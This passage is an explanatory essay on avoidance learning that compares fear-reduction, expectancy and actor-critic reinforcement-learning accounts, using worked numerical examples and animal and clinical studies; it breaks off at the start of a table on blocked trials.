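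Many human fears also concern events that would be rare even if the fear were justified. Suppose someone believes that leaving the stove unchecked would cause a fire one night in a hundred. One unchecked night without a fire is then very weak evidence that leaving it unchecked is safe. If this person initially thought there was a 1% chance that it was safe, they would need about 460 such nights to reach even odds.

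By Bayes' rule, avoidance cannot make fear worse if protected trials leave belief unchanged, and unprotected trials in a safe situation should only weaken the fear. But anxiety disorders often do get worse, including in their early stages, when people do not yet protect themselves every time, so something other than avoidance must be increasing the fear.

Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that people may treat a harmless outcome as a near miss. Gamblers do something similar when they need a six, roll a five, and feel that a six is close. The paper's example is Susie, a patient who avoided coffee shops because she thought people would mock her clothes. If a friend took her to one and nobody mocked her, she might conclude from her own anxiety that she had barely escaped. In the formula, this amounts to treating b as zero, and if b is zero it stays zero whatever happens. The paper proposes brain-imaging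 experiments to test this hypothesis.

People may also take their own avoidance as a sign of danger, a possibility that *Avoidance and its bi-directional relationship with conditioned fear* lists as "behavior-as-information." Someone who always crosses the street to avoid a certain house may come to feel that the house must be dangerous. This counts the same evidence twice, since their belief in the danger made them cross.

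Susie's therapy also shows that a fear can weaken before the person gives up any protection. She believed that everyone who went into coffee shops was very well dressed, so she stood outside one for an hour, out of sight, and wrote down what people wore. Most were dressed casually, and she said this alone gave her the courage to start going in. While she avoided coffee shops, she could not find out whether people would mock her, but she could still check a belief behind that fear.

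### What expectations leave unexplained

In this theory, all responses are equally easy to learn. If a dog can learn "no shock if I jump" in a few trials, it should learn "no shock if I lift my paw" about as fast, but Brogden's dogs needed hundreds of trials to learn to lift a paw. Lovibond's model has the same weakness. A theorist could add that animals form some expectations more easily than others, but the reason would have to come from outside the theory, such as from Bolles's inborn defenses.

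Rats and dogs also probably don't reason with propositions. Moutoussis and colleagues therefore use the term "effective belief" for whatever belief would make a decision-maker behave as it does, even if it never represents that belief. By this definition, a dog can believe that staying is dangerous without having any thoughts about it. But the explanation could then become circular, because the only evidence for the belief may be the jumping it is supposed to explain. Experiments on people avoid this circularity because volunteers can report their expectations separately.

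Some avoidance also seems to occur without any expectation of harm, as in the volunteers who moved away from a shape more quickly even though they knew that no shock could come. The Wistar-Kyoto rats are even harder to explain, because they had tested the expectation in one extinction session and found it wrong, but still avoided at the start of the next.

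## Third explanation: a learned policy that no longer receives corrections

The Wistar-Kyoto rats would be less puzzling if their avoidance did not depend on what they expected. An animal might build up a tendency to respond while responding helps, then keep acting on it after the reasons for it are gone. The actor-critic, a type of reinforcement-learning program, is a precise version of this idea.

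The program has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic stores the value of each state. The actor stores the policy as a numerical preference for each action available in a state, and a higher preference makes that action more likely. After every action, the learner computes the prediction error. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, a review of how the brain deals with threats, explain that this error both corrects the critic's estimate of the state's value and raises or lowers the actor's preference for the action just taken.

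The critic and the actor resemble Mowrer's two factors. A state that leads to shock acquires a negative value, much as a warning signal becomes frightening. Moving from that state to a safe one produces a positive prediction error, which strengthens the response as relief does in Mowrer's theory. But the actor stores only the strength of each preference, not the reason for it, so a strong preference for jumping contains no information about shocks.

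### A worked example

Suppose a shock counts as a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. The experimenter first blocks the barrier, so the dog cannot jump, and gives it shocks until the critic's estimates settle. The shock comes one step after the darkness, so the darkness has a value of 0.9 × −1, or −0.9. Then the experimenter unblocks the barrier. The dog has no preference yet between jumping and staying, and on this trial it happens to jump. It gets no shock, so r is 0, and it lands in a lit compartment with a value of 0:

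δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−0.9) = +0.9

The error is large even though nothing happened, because the critic had predicted something bad. For a sleeping dog, the error would be zero.

If the critic moves by a tenth of the error and the actor by half of it, the value of the darkness rises to −0.81 and the preference for jumping goes from 0 to 0.45. The next jump gives an error of 0.81, the one after that 0.73, and the errors keep shrinking. The table follows the dog through its successful jumps. Its last column uses a common rule in which the chance of each response is proportional to *e* raised to the preference for that response, with the preference for staying held at 0.

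| Jumps so far | Value of the darkness | Error on the next jump | Preference for jumping | Chance of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.81 | +0.81 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 5 | −0.53 | +0.53 | 1.84 | 86% |
| 10 | −0.31 | +0.31 | 2.93 | 95% |
| 20 | −0.11 | +0.11 | 3.95 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 99% |

### Why the jump does not fade

The second column roughly corresponds to the fading fear that should end the jumping, according to two-factor theory. But the actor adds each error to its preference, so an error of zero leaves the preference unchanged. Jumping would weaken only if a jump turned out worse than the critic predicted, and a jump from a state worth 0 to another state worth 0 turns out exactly as predicted. This also fits the calm of experienced dogs, since the critic can give the darkness a value of 0 while the actor's preference for jumping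 remains strong.

A habit of working for food, by contrast, is corrected when the food stops. If a rat has learned that pressing a lever is worth 0.9 and the pellets stop, its next press gives an error of −0.9, so its preference for pressing falls.

The effort of jumping need not wear the habit down once the fear has gone. If each jump carries an effort penalty of 0.05, the critic learns to predict that penalty too. The value of the darkness then settles at −0.05 instead of 0, and the error on each jump is again zero.

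The dog can discover that the shock has gone only by staying, and staying once is not enough. The critic still gives the moment of shock a value of −1, so a dog that stays first gets an error of 0.9 × −1 − (−0.05), or −0.85, which makes it less likely to stay next time. When that moment then passes without a shock, its value rises by a tenth. Staying begins to give a positive error only after 28 harmless trials. With the cost included, the dog stays on about 14 trials in 1,000, so this would take some 2,000 trials, and probably more, because staying early on makes the dog less likely to stay later. The Bayesian learner in the earlier example needed three unprotected trials to revise its belief. The exact figures depend on the learning rates chosen here, but a learner that changes its estimates in small steps will always need more unprotected trials than one that reasons from the evidence.

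### A rule that lets the habit fade

Whether a preference persists once the error reaches zero depends on how the actor stores it. In *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) simulated rats that could press a lever during a 60-second tone to avoid a series of shocks. A shock counted as −4 and a press as −0.2. The simulated rat chose among 100 actions, because real rats also groom and rear up. Each update moves the preference a small fraction of the way toward the latest error, instead of adding the error to it, so the preference decays toward zero when the errors reach zero. At their learning rate, each press would remove half a percent of the preference, so about 139 presses would halve it.

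In an actor-critic model, persistence therefore depends on the kind of actor. An actor that adds up its errors can explain the persistence of Solomon and Wynne's dogs. An actor that tracks its latest errors behaves more as two-factor theory predicts, and Myers and colleagues used one to reproduce the extinction seen in ordinary laboratory rats.

Myers and colleagues built the model to explain a difference between two strains of rat. Sprague Dawley rats avoid less at the start of a session than they did at the end of the previous one, and then recover, a pattern called warm-up. Wistar-Kyoto rats don't show this drop. The researchers could make the simulated Sprague Dawley rat behave like a Wistar-Kyoto rat by changing three settings: how readily it tries new actions, how strongly it repeats recent actions whether or not they worked, and how fast the critic learns. The model also predicted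 that the difference would remain if the gap between sessions were shortened from 48 hours to 24, and an experiment with real rats confirmed this.

This explains only part of what the Wistar-Kyoto rats did in extinction. An animal with no warm-up should start each day where it left off, but those rats started above that level.

### The seconds that the learner no longer visits

The worked example treats the whole warning period as one state. *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) divides it into a sequence of moments. "Temporal difference" refers to learning from the gap between one prediction and the next, as in the formula above.

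In their model, six states cover the period of about ten seconds from the start of the light to the shock. Each state leads to the next unless the agent jumps the barrier, which carries a small penalty and leads to a series of safe states. The agent doesn't need to know this sequence, because repeated passes that end in shock carry the negative value backward from the last state to the first. If the shock is again worth −1 and γ is 0.9, the values of the six states settle at −0.59, −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.90 and −1.

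Moutoussis and colleagues describe a simulation in which the agent first received shocks that it could not avoid. The simulation then made jumping possible and turned off the shock at the same moment. The agent quickly learned to jump from the first state, as rodents do in the same procedure, even though no jump ever prevented a shock. The value of the first state improved, but the values of later states hardly changed because the agent almost never reached them.

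This is close to Solomon and Wynne's principle of anxiety conservation. In the model, the stored values also discourage waiting. Suppose the first state's value has recovered to 0 and the agent hesitates there. It moves into the second state, still worth −0.66, and the error is 0.9 × −0.66, or about −0.59, although no shock has come. The hesitation lowers the first state's value to −0.06, so the next prompt jump produces a small positive error, which slightly strengthens jumping. Levis's rats similarly ran early again after they had stayed long enough to see the light.

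Even so, the model predicts that avoidance will eventually end by itself. Occasionally the agent jumps late, say in the third state, four seconds into the trial. No shock follows, so the third state becomes slightly less aversive and the agent slightly more likely to reach it again. After enough late jumps, the early states are no longer aversive, and the agent begins to explore later ones. It jumps later and later until it waits out the whole period, including the moment when the shock used to come.

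The drift is slow partly because late jumps are rare at first, and each one corrects only the moments the agent reached. The incentive to wait is also weak. In the arithmetic used here, waiting helps only because the penalty for jumping counts for less when it comes later, so delaying a jump with a penalty of 0.05 by one state reduces the discounted penalty by 0.005. The agent doesn't gain even that until the next state has lost its bad value.

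Under the expectancy theory, late jumps alone should not weaken the habit. Experimenters could test this by making animals jump late without ever letting them stay through the ten seconds. If the habit weakened, something other than a belief about staying would have to be maintaining it.

### What dopamine does

The actor-critic has attracted neuroscientists partly because the brain seems to produce a signal like its prediction error. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine fire in brief bursts when a reward is better than predicted. Lloyd and Dayan place the critic in the ventral striatum, which receives much of this dopamine, and more tentatively place the actor in the dorsal striatum just above it. If the absence of an expected shock produces a positive prediction error, dopamine should also rise when an animal avoids a shock.

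Experiments with drugs give this some support. Drugs that block D2 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, leave animals able to learn that a signal predicts shock but interfere with their learning to avoid it. The effect is reliable enough that researchers have used it to screen for new antipsychotic drugs. One interpretation is that the critic still learns and the actor does not. Lloyd and Dayan also discuss the possibility that the drugs may make rats freeze more after a shock, which would prevent them from jumping whatever they had learned. Actor-critic accounts have mostly ignored inborn defenses such as freezing, so, like the expectancy theory, they have difficulty explaining Brogden's paw-lifting dogs.

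Researchers have also measured dopamine from moment to moment in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum. When rats could not avoid the shock, the warning signal lowered their dopamine. When they could, dopamine rose on trials in which they avoided the shock and fell on trials in which they failed. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* proposes a theory consistent with these results, in which the signal at first predicts shock, dopamine falls, and the rat freezes, which interferes with avoidance. With practice the signal comes to predict safety, and the rise in dopamine when it starts then promotes the avoidance response.

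This does not fit the worked example, in which darkness has a value of 0 for a practiced dog and should cause no burst of dopamine. Lloyd and Dayan propose that the brain represents safety and danger separately. Dopamine would signal the prospect of reaching safety, and something else, perhaps serotonin, would signal the danger, so a threatening state could be bad overall and still raise dopamine. They admit that recordings from serotonin neurons have so far not supported this idea. But if the warning signal keeps raising dopamine in a practiced animal, it may keep encouraging the response, and the absence of corrections would be only part of the reason the habit lasts.

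*Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* (Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2006) considers a related possibility for people, that avoiding harm is itself a reward and so reinforces the response every time. But a learner driven by prediction errors would soon fully predict a reward that comes on every trial, and the error would fall to zero as before.

### Avoidance as habit

Computer scientists call the actor's preferences model-free because they record how well an action has gone in the past but not what it leads to. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and chooses by looking ahead. The expectancy theory treats the dog as a model-based learner, which jumps because it can foresee the shock. Many psychologists think that people and animals use both methods. In these dual-system accounts, the expected outcome controls an action at first, but with long practice the action becomes a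 habit. The animal then performs it whenever the situation arises, whether or not it still cares about the outcome. Someone who goes back to check a door they know is locked may be acting from habit in this sense.

Experimenters test for habit by changing the value of the outcome away from the task. For example, they might feed a rat until it no longer wants pellets, then see whether it still presses the lever for them. In an avoidance experiment, they have to make the shock matter less. Lloyd and Dayan describe work by Fernando and colleagues, who gave rats shocks together with morphine or amphetamine, both of which dull pain. Afterward the rats made fewer responses to avoid shock. They had learned about the milder shock without making the response, so an actor with fixed preferences would have kept responding. These rats were therefore responding at least partly because of the shock they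 expected to prevent, and people have shown the same sensitivity in similar tests. This counts against the idea that all well-learned avoidance is habit, although rats with much longer training might have responded differently.

The D2 experiments suggest the opposite. A rat trained while on the drug learns that the signal predicts shock. A model-based learner could use that knowledge to look ahead, so it should start avoiding the shock as soon as the drug wears off. Instead, the rat learns to avoid it gradually, as an untrained rat would. Lloyd and Dayan regard this as unexplained.

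## Whether avoidance outlasts fear, and how long it lasts

The three explanations make different predictions about whether a dog that is still jumping long after the shocks have stopped is afraid of the dark.

Under Mowrer's theory, a dog should stop jumping once it has lost its fear. But under the principle of anxiety conservation, it should stay afraid of the later seconds of darkness, because it always jumps before they come.

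In Seligman and Johnston's theory, a dog can lose its fear completely and keep jumping. In Lovibond's, the dog is calm when it can jump and frightened when it can't. The actor-critic model also predicts that fear will fade, if we treat the critic's value as a measure of fear. In the worked example, the value of the darkness rises from −0.90 to −0.35 after 9 jumps and to −0.05 after 27, while the preference for jumping keeps growing.

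| Explanation | Fear of the signal when the animal can respond | Fear of the signal when it can't | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear reduction, simplest form | Fades | Fades | Fades with the fear |
| Fear reduction with anxiety conservation | Low, because the animal leaves early | High in the later seconds | Lasts while the later seconds are frightening |
| Expectancy, Seligman and Johnston | Fades | Fades | Lasts |
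| Expectancy, Lovibond | Low | High | Lasts |
| Actor-critic that adds up its errors | Fades | Fades, except for moments the animal no longer reaches | Lasts |

A dog's calm in the two-compartment box is therefore weak evidence that it no longer fears the signal. Presenting the signal where the animal can't make its avoidance response is more informative.

### Measuring a rat's fear by its appetite

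William Estes and B. F. Skinner showed in 1941 that a hungry rat pressing a lever for food slows down or stops when it hears a tone that has been followed by shock. Experimenters score this by dividing the number of presses during the tone by the total number during the tone and an equal period just before it. A rat that presses 20 times in the minute before a one-minute tone and 5 times during it scores 5/25, or 0.2. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing scores 0.

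Kamin, Brimer and Black used this method in 1963. They taught rats to press a lever for food and then, in a different box, to avoid shock by running between two compartments. Some rats stopped training after a single avoidance, and others after 3, 9 or 27 in a row. They then presented the warning signal while the rats were pressing for food. The signal suppressed pressing more in rats trained to 9 avoidances than in those trained to one, but less in rats trained to 27 than in those trained to 9. The most practiced rats were therefore no longer the most afraid, although they still showed some fear.

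The early rise is easy to explain, since a rat that trains for longer usually gets more shocks. The later decline could be ordinary extinction, because a rat that avoids 27 times in a row experiences the signal 27 times without a shock. Starr and Mineka (1977) tested this by pairing each avoiding rat with a partner that received the same signals and shocks at the same times but could not control them. The avoiding rats were less afraid after 27 avoidances than after 9. Their partners, which had experienced the same harmless signals, did not lose their fear in this way.

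Starr and Mineka then gave some of the helpless partners an extra stimulus whenever the avoiding rat made its response. These rats lost their fear too, so control over the shock was not essential. The important factor seems to have been a clear sign that the danger had passed, which an avoiding rat gets from its own movements.

Mineka and Gino (1980) compared fear and avoidance in well-trained rats. Fear was again lower after 27 avoidances than after 9, but avoidance did not show a matching decline. Neuenschwander, Fabrigoule and Mackintosh (1987) continued training well after rats had mastered the response, and the rats kept avoiding even as their fear of the warning signal fell.

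These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest fear-reduction theory, in which the response should weaken along with the fear. They also fit poorly with Lovibond's model, although it allows for calm avoidance. A rat in the food box cannot run to the other compartment, so the model predicts that the signal will frighten it fully, however often it has avoided. Anxiety conservation has a similar problem, because the rat cannot cut the signal short in the food box. Seligman and Johnston's theory and the actor-critic fit the results better.

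The rats that had avoided only nine times were more afraid, although they had never received a shock in the food box either. This counts against a possible defense of Lovibond's model, that the other rats were less afraid because they felt safer in that box.

### Hormones and quick jumps

Coover, Ursin and Levine (1973) found that rats' levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone, were high early in avoidance training and lower once the rats were avoiding reliably. This is weaker evidence that fear fades than the evidence from suppression of food-seeking, because shocks and unfamiliar places also raise corticosterone. A practiced rat gets few shocks in a box it knows well, so its level might have dropped even if the signal still frightened it.

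Solomon and Wynne argued in 1953 that their well-trained dogs often jumped within a second or two, before the slow bodily reaction of fear could have developed. They also noticed that when a dog was unusually slow on one trial, it sometimes became visibly upset just after it jumped, and then jumped quickly on the next few trials.

The bodily reaction came too late to cause the jump, but fear as a state of the brain could start sooner, so the timing does not rule it out. Drivers often brake before their hearts start pounding, but most people would still say they braked because they saw danger.

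Krypotos and colleagues present the dogs as some of the first evidence that avoidance doesn't need fear, since so many harmless trials should have extinguished the dogs' fear. But Solomon, Kamin and Wynne didn't measure fear separately during those trials, and if anxiety conservation is right, some of it may have survived. The rat experiments are better evidence because the experimenters measured fear directly.

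### How much fear is enough?

Supporters of two-factor theory defended it with their own experiments. McAllister, McAllister and colleagues (1986) paired a signal with shocks, then let rats escape the signal and the place by jumping a hurdle. The rats got no more shocks, so only a reduction in fear could reward the jumping. They learned to jump and kept jumping for many trials. This shows that fear can support a habit for longer than critics had assumed, at least after strong conditioning.

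Levis and Boyd (1979) measured fear in rats that had learned to avoid a shock preceded by a warning in several stages. Rats that still avoided the shock reliably were still afraid, particularly of the stages closest to it, which they rarely reached. Kamin's rats may have differed because their warning signal did not change in stages.

Another defense is that very little fear may be enough to trigger a well-practiced response. Kamin, Brimer and Black's most practiced rats were still somewhat afraid. The suppression test could also miss slight fear, since a hungry rat may keep pressing the lever even if it is uneasy.

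The argument that remaining fear sustains avoidance works for 27 trials but less well for 200, by which point ordinary extinction should have left practically no fear. It therefore needs something that keeps fear above a certain level, such as Solomon and Wynne's partial irreversibility, or something that renews it, such as Levis's later stages. It also has to explain why the dogs' jumps became quicker, even though less fear means less relief and so a smaller reward.

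### Fear and avoidance in patients

Stanley Rachman and Ray Hodgson raised the same issue about patients in two articles in 1974. Clinicians can assess a phobia by what the patient reports feeling, how their body reacts, and what they avoid. Rachman and Hodgson pointed out that these measures often disagree and can change at different speeds during treatment, which they called desynchrony. After therapy, a patient might ride the bus every day and still dread it, or stop dreading it and still walk. Rachman and Hodgson suggested that the measures agree most closely when fear is strong.

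Krypotos and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence and the animal experiments that fear sometimes maintains avoidance and sometimes doesn't. But reports from patients don't easily distinguish the theories. A woman who says that buses no longer bother her may be calm only because she never takes one. Lovibond's model predicts this, and so would Mowrer's, because a person who stays away from the signal has nothing to set off the fear. She would have to ride a bus to find out whether her fear has gone.

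Gillan and colleagues (2014) came closer to separating avoidance from expected harm in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients and healthy volunteers practiced responses that prevented shocks from two electrodes, and the experimenters then disconnected one. After long training, patients kept responding to that electrode's warning signal more than healthy volunteers did. The groups did not differ in conditioned fear or in understanding which signals still meant shock, so the patients' extra responses look like habit. But their disorder might also have made them want to respond just in case, which would be hard to tell apart from habit.

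Fear can also outlast avoidance. *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders* (Dymond, 2019), a review of how experimenters extinguish avoidance in people, describes a procedure in which the shocks continue whatever the person does. People eventually stop responding because it no longer helps, but they remain afraid of the signal. Fear therefore isn't sufficient for avoidance either. The animal or person must also have a response that seems to work.

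### How long avoidance lasts

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne's dogs kept jumping through 200 trials without shock, at ten trials a day. The experimenters stopped counting there, so nobody knows how much longer the dogs would have continued. People still often cite the number as a measure of how long avoidance lasts.

Avoidance in ordinary laboratory rats usually declines sooner, within some hundreds of trials after the shocks end and often within far fewer. It still outlasts comparable escape behavior. Sheffield and Temmer (1950) trained rats to run down an alley either to escape a shock or to avoid one, and the rats that had learned to avoid kept running longer after the shocks ended.

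Some explanations of the dogs' behavior don't fit the rats. The actor-critic in the worked example would need about 2,000 trials to learn that staying is safe, far more than most rats need. The Bayesian learner that believes its response never fails would learn this only if it sometimes failed to respond.

Lapses may explain much of the difference between species. The Bayesian learner in the earlier example needed only three unprotected trials to revise its belief. A rat that misses one signal in 20 will have three such trials after about 60 signals, while a dog that misses one in 200 will need about 600. A frightened dog jumps a barrier easily and so rarely misses, whereas pressing a lever is an unnatural response for a rat. Animals that lapse least should therefore persist longest, which experimenters could check within a single group.

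The two strains of rat studied by Myers and colleagues differ in how they begin a session. Sprague Dawley rats are slow to start responding, a pattern called warm-up, while Wistar-Kyoto rats respond at once. The standard procedure has 20 trials per session and a session every other day. Warm-up also occurs in extinction. A rat that failed to respond to the first two signals of each session would experience 24 signals without responding and without harm over the 12 extinction sessions that the researchers simulated. Wistar-Kyoto rats miss this evidence that the signal is now harmless. Myers and colleagues suggest that the lack of warm-up may be part of the reason these rats learn avoidance faster and extinguish more slowly.

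Their simulations point to another cause. Changing how fast the critic learned strongly affected how quickly avoidance extinguished, but had little effect on how quickly the simulated rat learned to avoid or on its warm-up. How long an animal keeps avoiding may therefore depend on a different part of the learning process than how quickly it learned to avoid, even though fast learning and persistence occur together in Wistar-Kyoto rats.

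Experiments on people have given mixed results. Banks used a light to warn of a shock and found that people's avoidance was not especially resistant to extinction. Levis's laboratory then gave volunteers warnings in stages, as it had done with rats. Malloy and Levis (1988) and Williams and Levis (1991) reported avoidance that persisted through long runs of trials without shock, and Dymond cites both as evidence that people can be as persistent as animals.

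In many of these experiments, people avoid shock by pressing a button, which takes almost no effort. A volunteer who suspects that the shocks have ended still has little reason to stop pressing, since being wrong would hurt. Continuing to press is sensible, so it may not help explain why someone gives up a job or friends to avoid a harmless situation. Experiments in which people lose money or some other reward by avoiding are a better comparison.

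### Compared with intermittent reward

Rewarded behavior, like avoidance, can persist long after the reason for it has gone. A rat that has received food for only some of its lever presses keeps pressing much longer after the food ends than a rat that received food for every press, which soon stops. Skinner reported that pigeons on special schedules of occasional reward pecked as many as 10,000 times after the reward had ended. In a doctoral thesis, Hilton (1967) calls this partial reinforcement effect frequent and easy to replicate, although most of the evidence comes from instrumental learning. Researchers had great difficulty producing it reliably in classical conditioning experiments with animals.

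The raw numbers of pecks and jumps are not comparable, because pigeons peck quickly and a dog jumps only ten times a day. But the two animals persist for similar reasons. A pigeon that has often pecked a hundred times without getting food cannot tell from another hundred unrewarded pecks that the food has stopped, and a dog that jumps before the shock is due cannot tell that the shock has stopped.

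If this is right, occasional failure should have opposite effects on behavior that earns food and on avoidance. It makes the end of the food harder to notice. In avoidance, the animal or person sometimes gets a shock despite responding, so the change is obvious when the shocks stop. In an experiment by Xia and colleagues (2017), which Dymond describes, people whose response had worked only some of the time gave it up faster than people whose response had always worked, and people whose response had never worked gave it up fastest.

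Bayes' rule gives the same order. Suppose a response prevents half the shocks, and the learner starts with a 1 percent belief that the situation is safe. If the danger were still real, half of the trials with the response would bring a shock, so seven harmless trials would raise the belief in safety to just over one half. If the response prevented every shock, trials with the response would never raise that belief. But two-factor theory could explain the result too, because a response that often fails brings less relief and should produce a weaker habit.

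A reliable response is therefore one condition that prolongs avoidance. There is some evidence that avoidance also lasts longer when the response comes naturally to the animal, when responding takes little effort, and when the warning changes in distinct stages. Solomon and Wynne also considered the strength of the shock very important, but their experiment combined several of these conditions, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

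Comparing experiments is harder still because, as Dymond notes, researchers often use the word "extinction" for two different procedures in experiments with people. In some, the shocks stop but the volunteers can still respond, while in others the experimenters also prevent the response. Avoidance should look far more persistent in the first kind.

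## Response prevention and flooding

In response prevention, an experimenter gives the warning signal without the shock and blocks the avoidance response, so the animal has to stay and can learn that no shock follows. Flooding is prolonged exposure to a feared signal or situation at full strength. Animal researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, because an animal that cannot leave receives the whole signal.

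All three explanations predict that response prevention will weaken avoidance, but for different reasons. Under two-factor theory, a blocked dog sits through the late seconds of darkness that it usually escapes, so its fear of them extinguishes and jumping then brings little relief. Under the expectancy theory, the block makes the dog test its expectation of a shock. In the actor-critic model, the block takes the learner through moments it had stopped visiting, and the critic corrects their values when no shock comes.

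The predictions differ once the experimenter removes the barrier. A dog that has learned that staying is safe should have no reason to jump. But an actor changes its preference for an action only when the animal performs or attempts it, so a dog that sat still behind the barrier could still prefer jumping as strongly as before.

### A glass barrier and a shock for jumping

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne put a sheet of glass between the two compartments on some trials to stop their dogs from jumping. Wyrwicka (1980) reports in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior* that the dogs stopped jumping when the glass was there but still jumped when it was absent. The dogs may have correctly learned that the darkness was safe with the glass in place, but they could not be sure from this that it was safe without the glass.

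The experimenters also tried punishment, shocking the dogs in the compartment they jumped into. Most dogs kept jumping, and some jumped faster than before. Some yelped as they jumped, apparently because they expected the shock. When the experimenters combined the two methods, most of the dogs stopped.

The expectancy theory can explain why the combination worked better. A dog that gets a shock for jumping learns that jumping is no longer safe, but it may still expect something worse if it stays. The glass lets it find out that staying is safe, and the shock gives it a reason to stay when the glass is gone.

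### Punishing avoidance with the original punisher

Punishment usually makes an act less frequent, but a shock for jumping made some dogs jump faster. Solomon described this as a general pattern in which punishing an avoidance response with the same unpleasant event that established it strengthens the response at first. After several punishments the response may weaken, but not always.

Carlsmith's 1961 experiment, which Solomon describes, tested whether it matters that the punishment matches the event an animal has learned to avoid. Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn. During extinction, he punished running, using the event the rats had learned to avoid for some and the other event for the rest. The rats that received the unfamiliar punisher stopped running sooner. The design included both shock-trained rats punished with the horn and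 horn-trained rats punished with shock, so the result can't simply mean that one punisher was harsher.

*The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) reviews several explanations of why punishment can strengthen a response that fear motivates. One is that a shock increases the fear that drives the response. A 1957 experiment supports this, as animals avoided at a higher rate during a stimulus that had come before shock. Another is that the shock itself provokes the act. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie remarked that the effect of punishment in training a dog to jump through a hoop depends on whether the trainer applies it to the front of the dog or the rear. A shock underfoot makes a dog leap, so a shock for leaping may produce more leaping. The last is that the shock restores the conditions of training. An animal that has stopped receiving shocks has some evidence that things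 have changed, and a new shock counters that evidence.

Carlsmith's result fits this last explanation best. If the two punishers were equally unpleasant, they should have caused about the same amount of fear, but only the original one brought back the situation in which the rat had learned to run. An experiment by Coulson and colleagues, which Dymond describes, also supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever to postpone shocks kept pressing at a higher rate when the shocks continued regardless of what they did than when the shocks stopped. Murray Sidman commented that shocks signal to the animal that it is in an avoidance situation.

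Dymond advises against punishing learned avoidance. Even when punishment stops the avoidance, it may do so only because shock tends to reduce many kinds of behavior at once. A rat that stops running after punishment may have learned that running is unnecessary, or it may just be doing less of everything.

### Baum's rats

The psychologist Morrie Baum studied response prevention in rats during the 1960s. His rats learned to avoid shock by jumping from an electrified grid floor to a safe ledge. He then confined them to the grid for a few minutes with the shock turned off. When they could reach the ledge again, they stopped jumping much sooner than rats he had not confined.

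Longer confinement made the rats give up the response faster, and rats that had received stronger shocks in training needed longer confinement. All three explanations fit the effect of duration, since longer confinement allows more extinction, more evidence and more corrections. The effect of shock strength is harder to explain with the expectancy theory. A minute without shock should be equally good evidence that shocks have stopped, however strong they were, although a rat that had received stronger shocks might want more evidence before it risked not responding.

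Baum also found that confinement worked better on badly frightened rats when they were with rats that were not afraid. A loud buzzer during the confinement helped too, as did a device that pushed the rat around the box. Baum thought that a frightened rat left alone tends to freeze, while company or disturbance gets it moving, so that it explores the grid and practices something other than fear. This resembles Bolles's idea that inborn defenses interfere with learning. These results fit poorly with the view that exposure works only when the animal attends closely to the signal.

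Calming the rat with a drug does not help in the same way. In one experiment, rats spent five minutes a day for four days on the grid where they had once received shocks. Rats given diazepam for these sessions avoided more afterward than rats given a placebo, and those on the higher dose avoided more than those on the lower one. The drugged rats may have learned less, or what they learned may not have carried over to the undrugged state.

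Wyrwicka cites a study by Prado-Alcalá in which response prevention sometimes failed unless the researchers also stimulated the rat's brain to produce behavior incompatible with avoidance.

She thinks the most effective procedure is to let the animal respond but keep the warning signal on afterward. In an experiment by Fonberg, the signal ended only after the dog had gone ten seconds without responding. The dogs stopped responding after four sessions, or 46 trials.

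Two-factor theory easily explains why the dog responds less when responding no longer ends the signal, because the response brings no relief. The actor-critic model can also explain it. After responding, the dog passes into later moments of the signal that the critic still rates as bad, so the prediction error is negative and the preference for responding falls. Expectancy theory has more trouble, since the dog still responds and still gets no shock. Its defenders would have to suppose that the dog had taken the end of the signal as proof that its response had worked.

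### Rats that stop running but stay afraid

Response prevention may end avoidance without ending fear. In the 1950s, Page blocked rats from leaving a compartment where they had received shocks. Their avoidance extinguished faster than that of rats on the ordinary extinction procedure, but when he later put food in the compartment, the blocked rats were slower than the others to go in and get it.

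Several later experiments also found that fear remained after response prevention, and Riccio and Silvestri called this the problem of residual fear in a 1973 article. Riddle (1976), in *Extinction of the avoidance response and fear reduction through second-order conditioning*, takes it as established that response prevention speeds up extinction but leaves more fear of the original situation than the traditional method does. Susan Mineka's 1979 review concluded that flooding can remove avoidance without removing the fear that is supposed to cause it.

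After response prevention, rats can stop avoiding but remain afraid, whereas well-trained rats lose much of their fear but keep avoiding. This is hard to explain with two-factor theory, because a rat that is still afraid should still find it rewarding to leave. It is also hard to explain with expectancy theory, under which the rat stops avoiding because it no longer expects a shock and should therefore be calm.

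A blocked rat may stop running without learning that the compartment is safe. After running at the closed door several times, it may learn only that running doesn't work. In the actor-critic model, each failed attempt leaves the rat in a place with negative value, so the error is negative or close to zero and the preference for running falls, while the place keeps much of its negative value. The rat may also pick up another habit, such as crouching, that competes with running when the door opens again.

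A simpler possibility is that blocked rats have spent less time with the signal. Ordinary extinction takes many trials, so a rat that stops running that way may have had far more harmless exposure to the signal than one that stopped after a few blocked trials. Shipley, Mock and Levis reported in 1971 that total exposure to the signal mattered more than whether the rat could respond. If so, Page's rats were still afraid because their treatment was short, and a longer block would have removed the fear as well. Baum's findings on duration are consistent with this, although he measured avoidance rather than fear.

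If the problem is too little exposure, a therapist should continue the exposure after the patient has stopped trying to escape. If the animal learns only that escape is useless, more time behind the barrier might not help unless something else shows the animal that it is safe.

### How long does a block have to last?

The worked example of the actor-critic gives a prediction about short blocks. For a practiced dog, the darkness has a value of −0.05, which equals the effort of a jump, and the moment when the shock used to come still has a value of −1. The experimenter blocks the jump and gives no shock. On every trial, the critic moves each value a tenth of the way toward what came next. For simplicity, the example assumes that the dog doesn't try to jump during the block. The last column gives the error if the block ended at that point and the dog jumped.

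| Blocked trials | Value of the moment when the shock was due | Value of the darkness | Error on the next free jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.05 | 0 |
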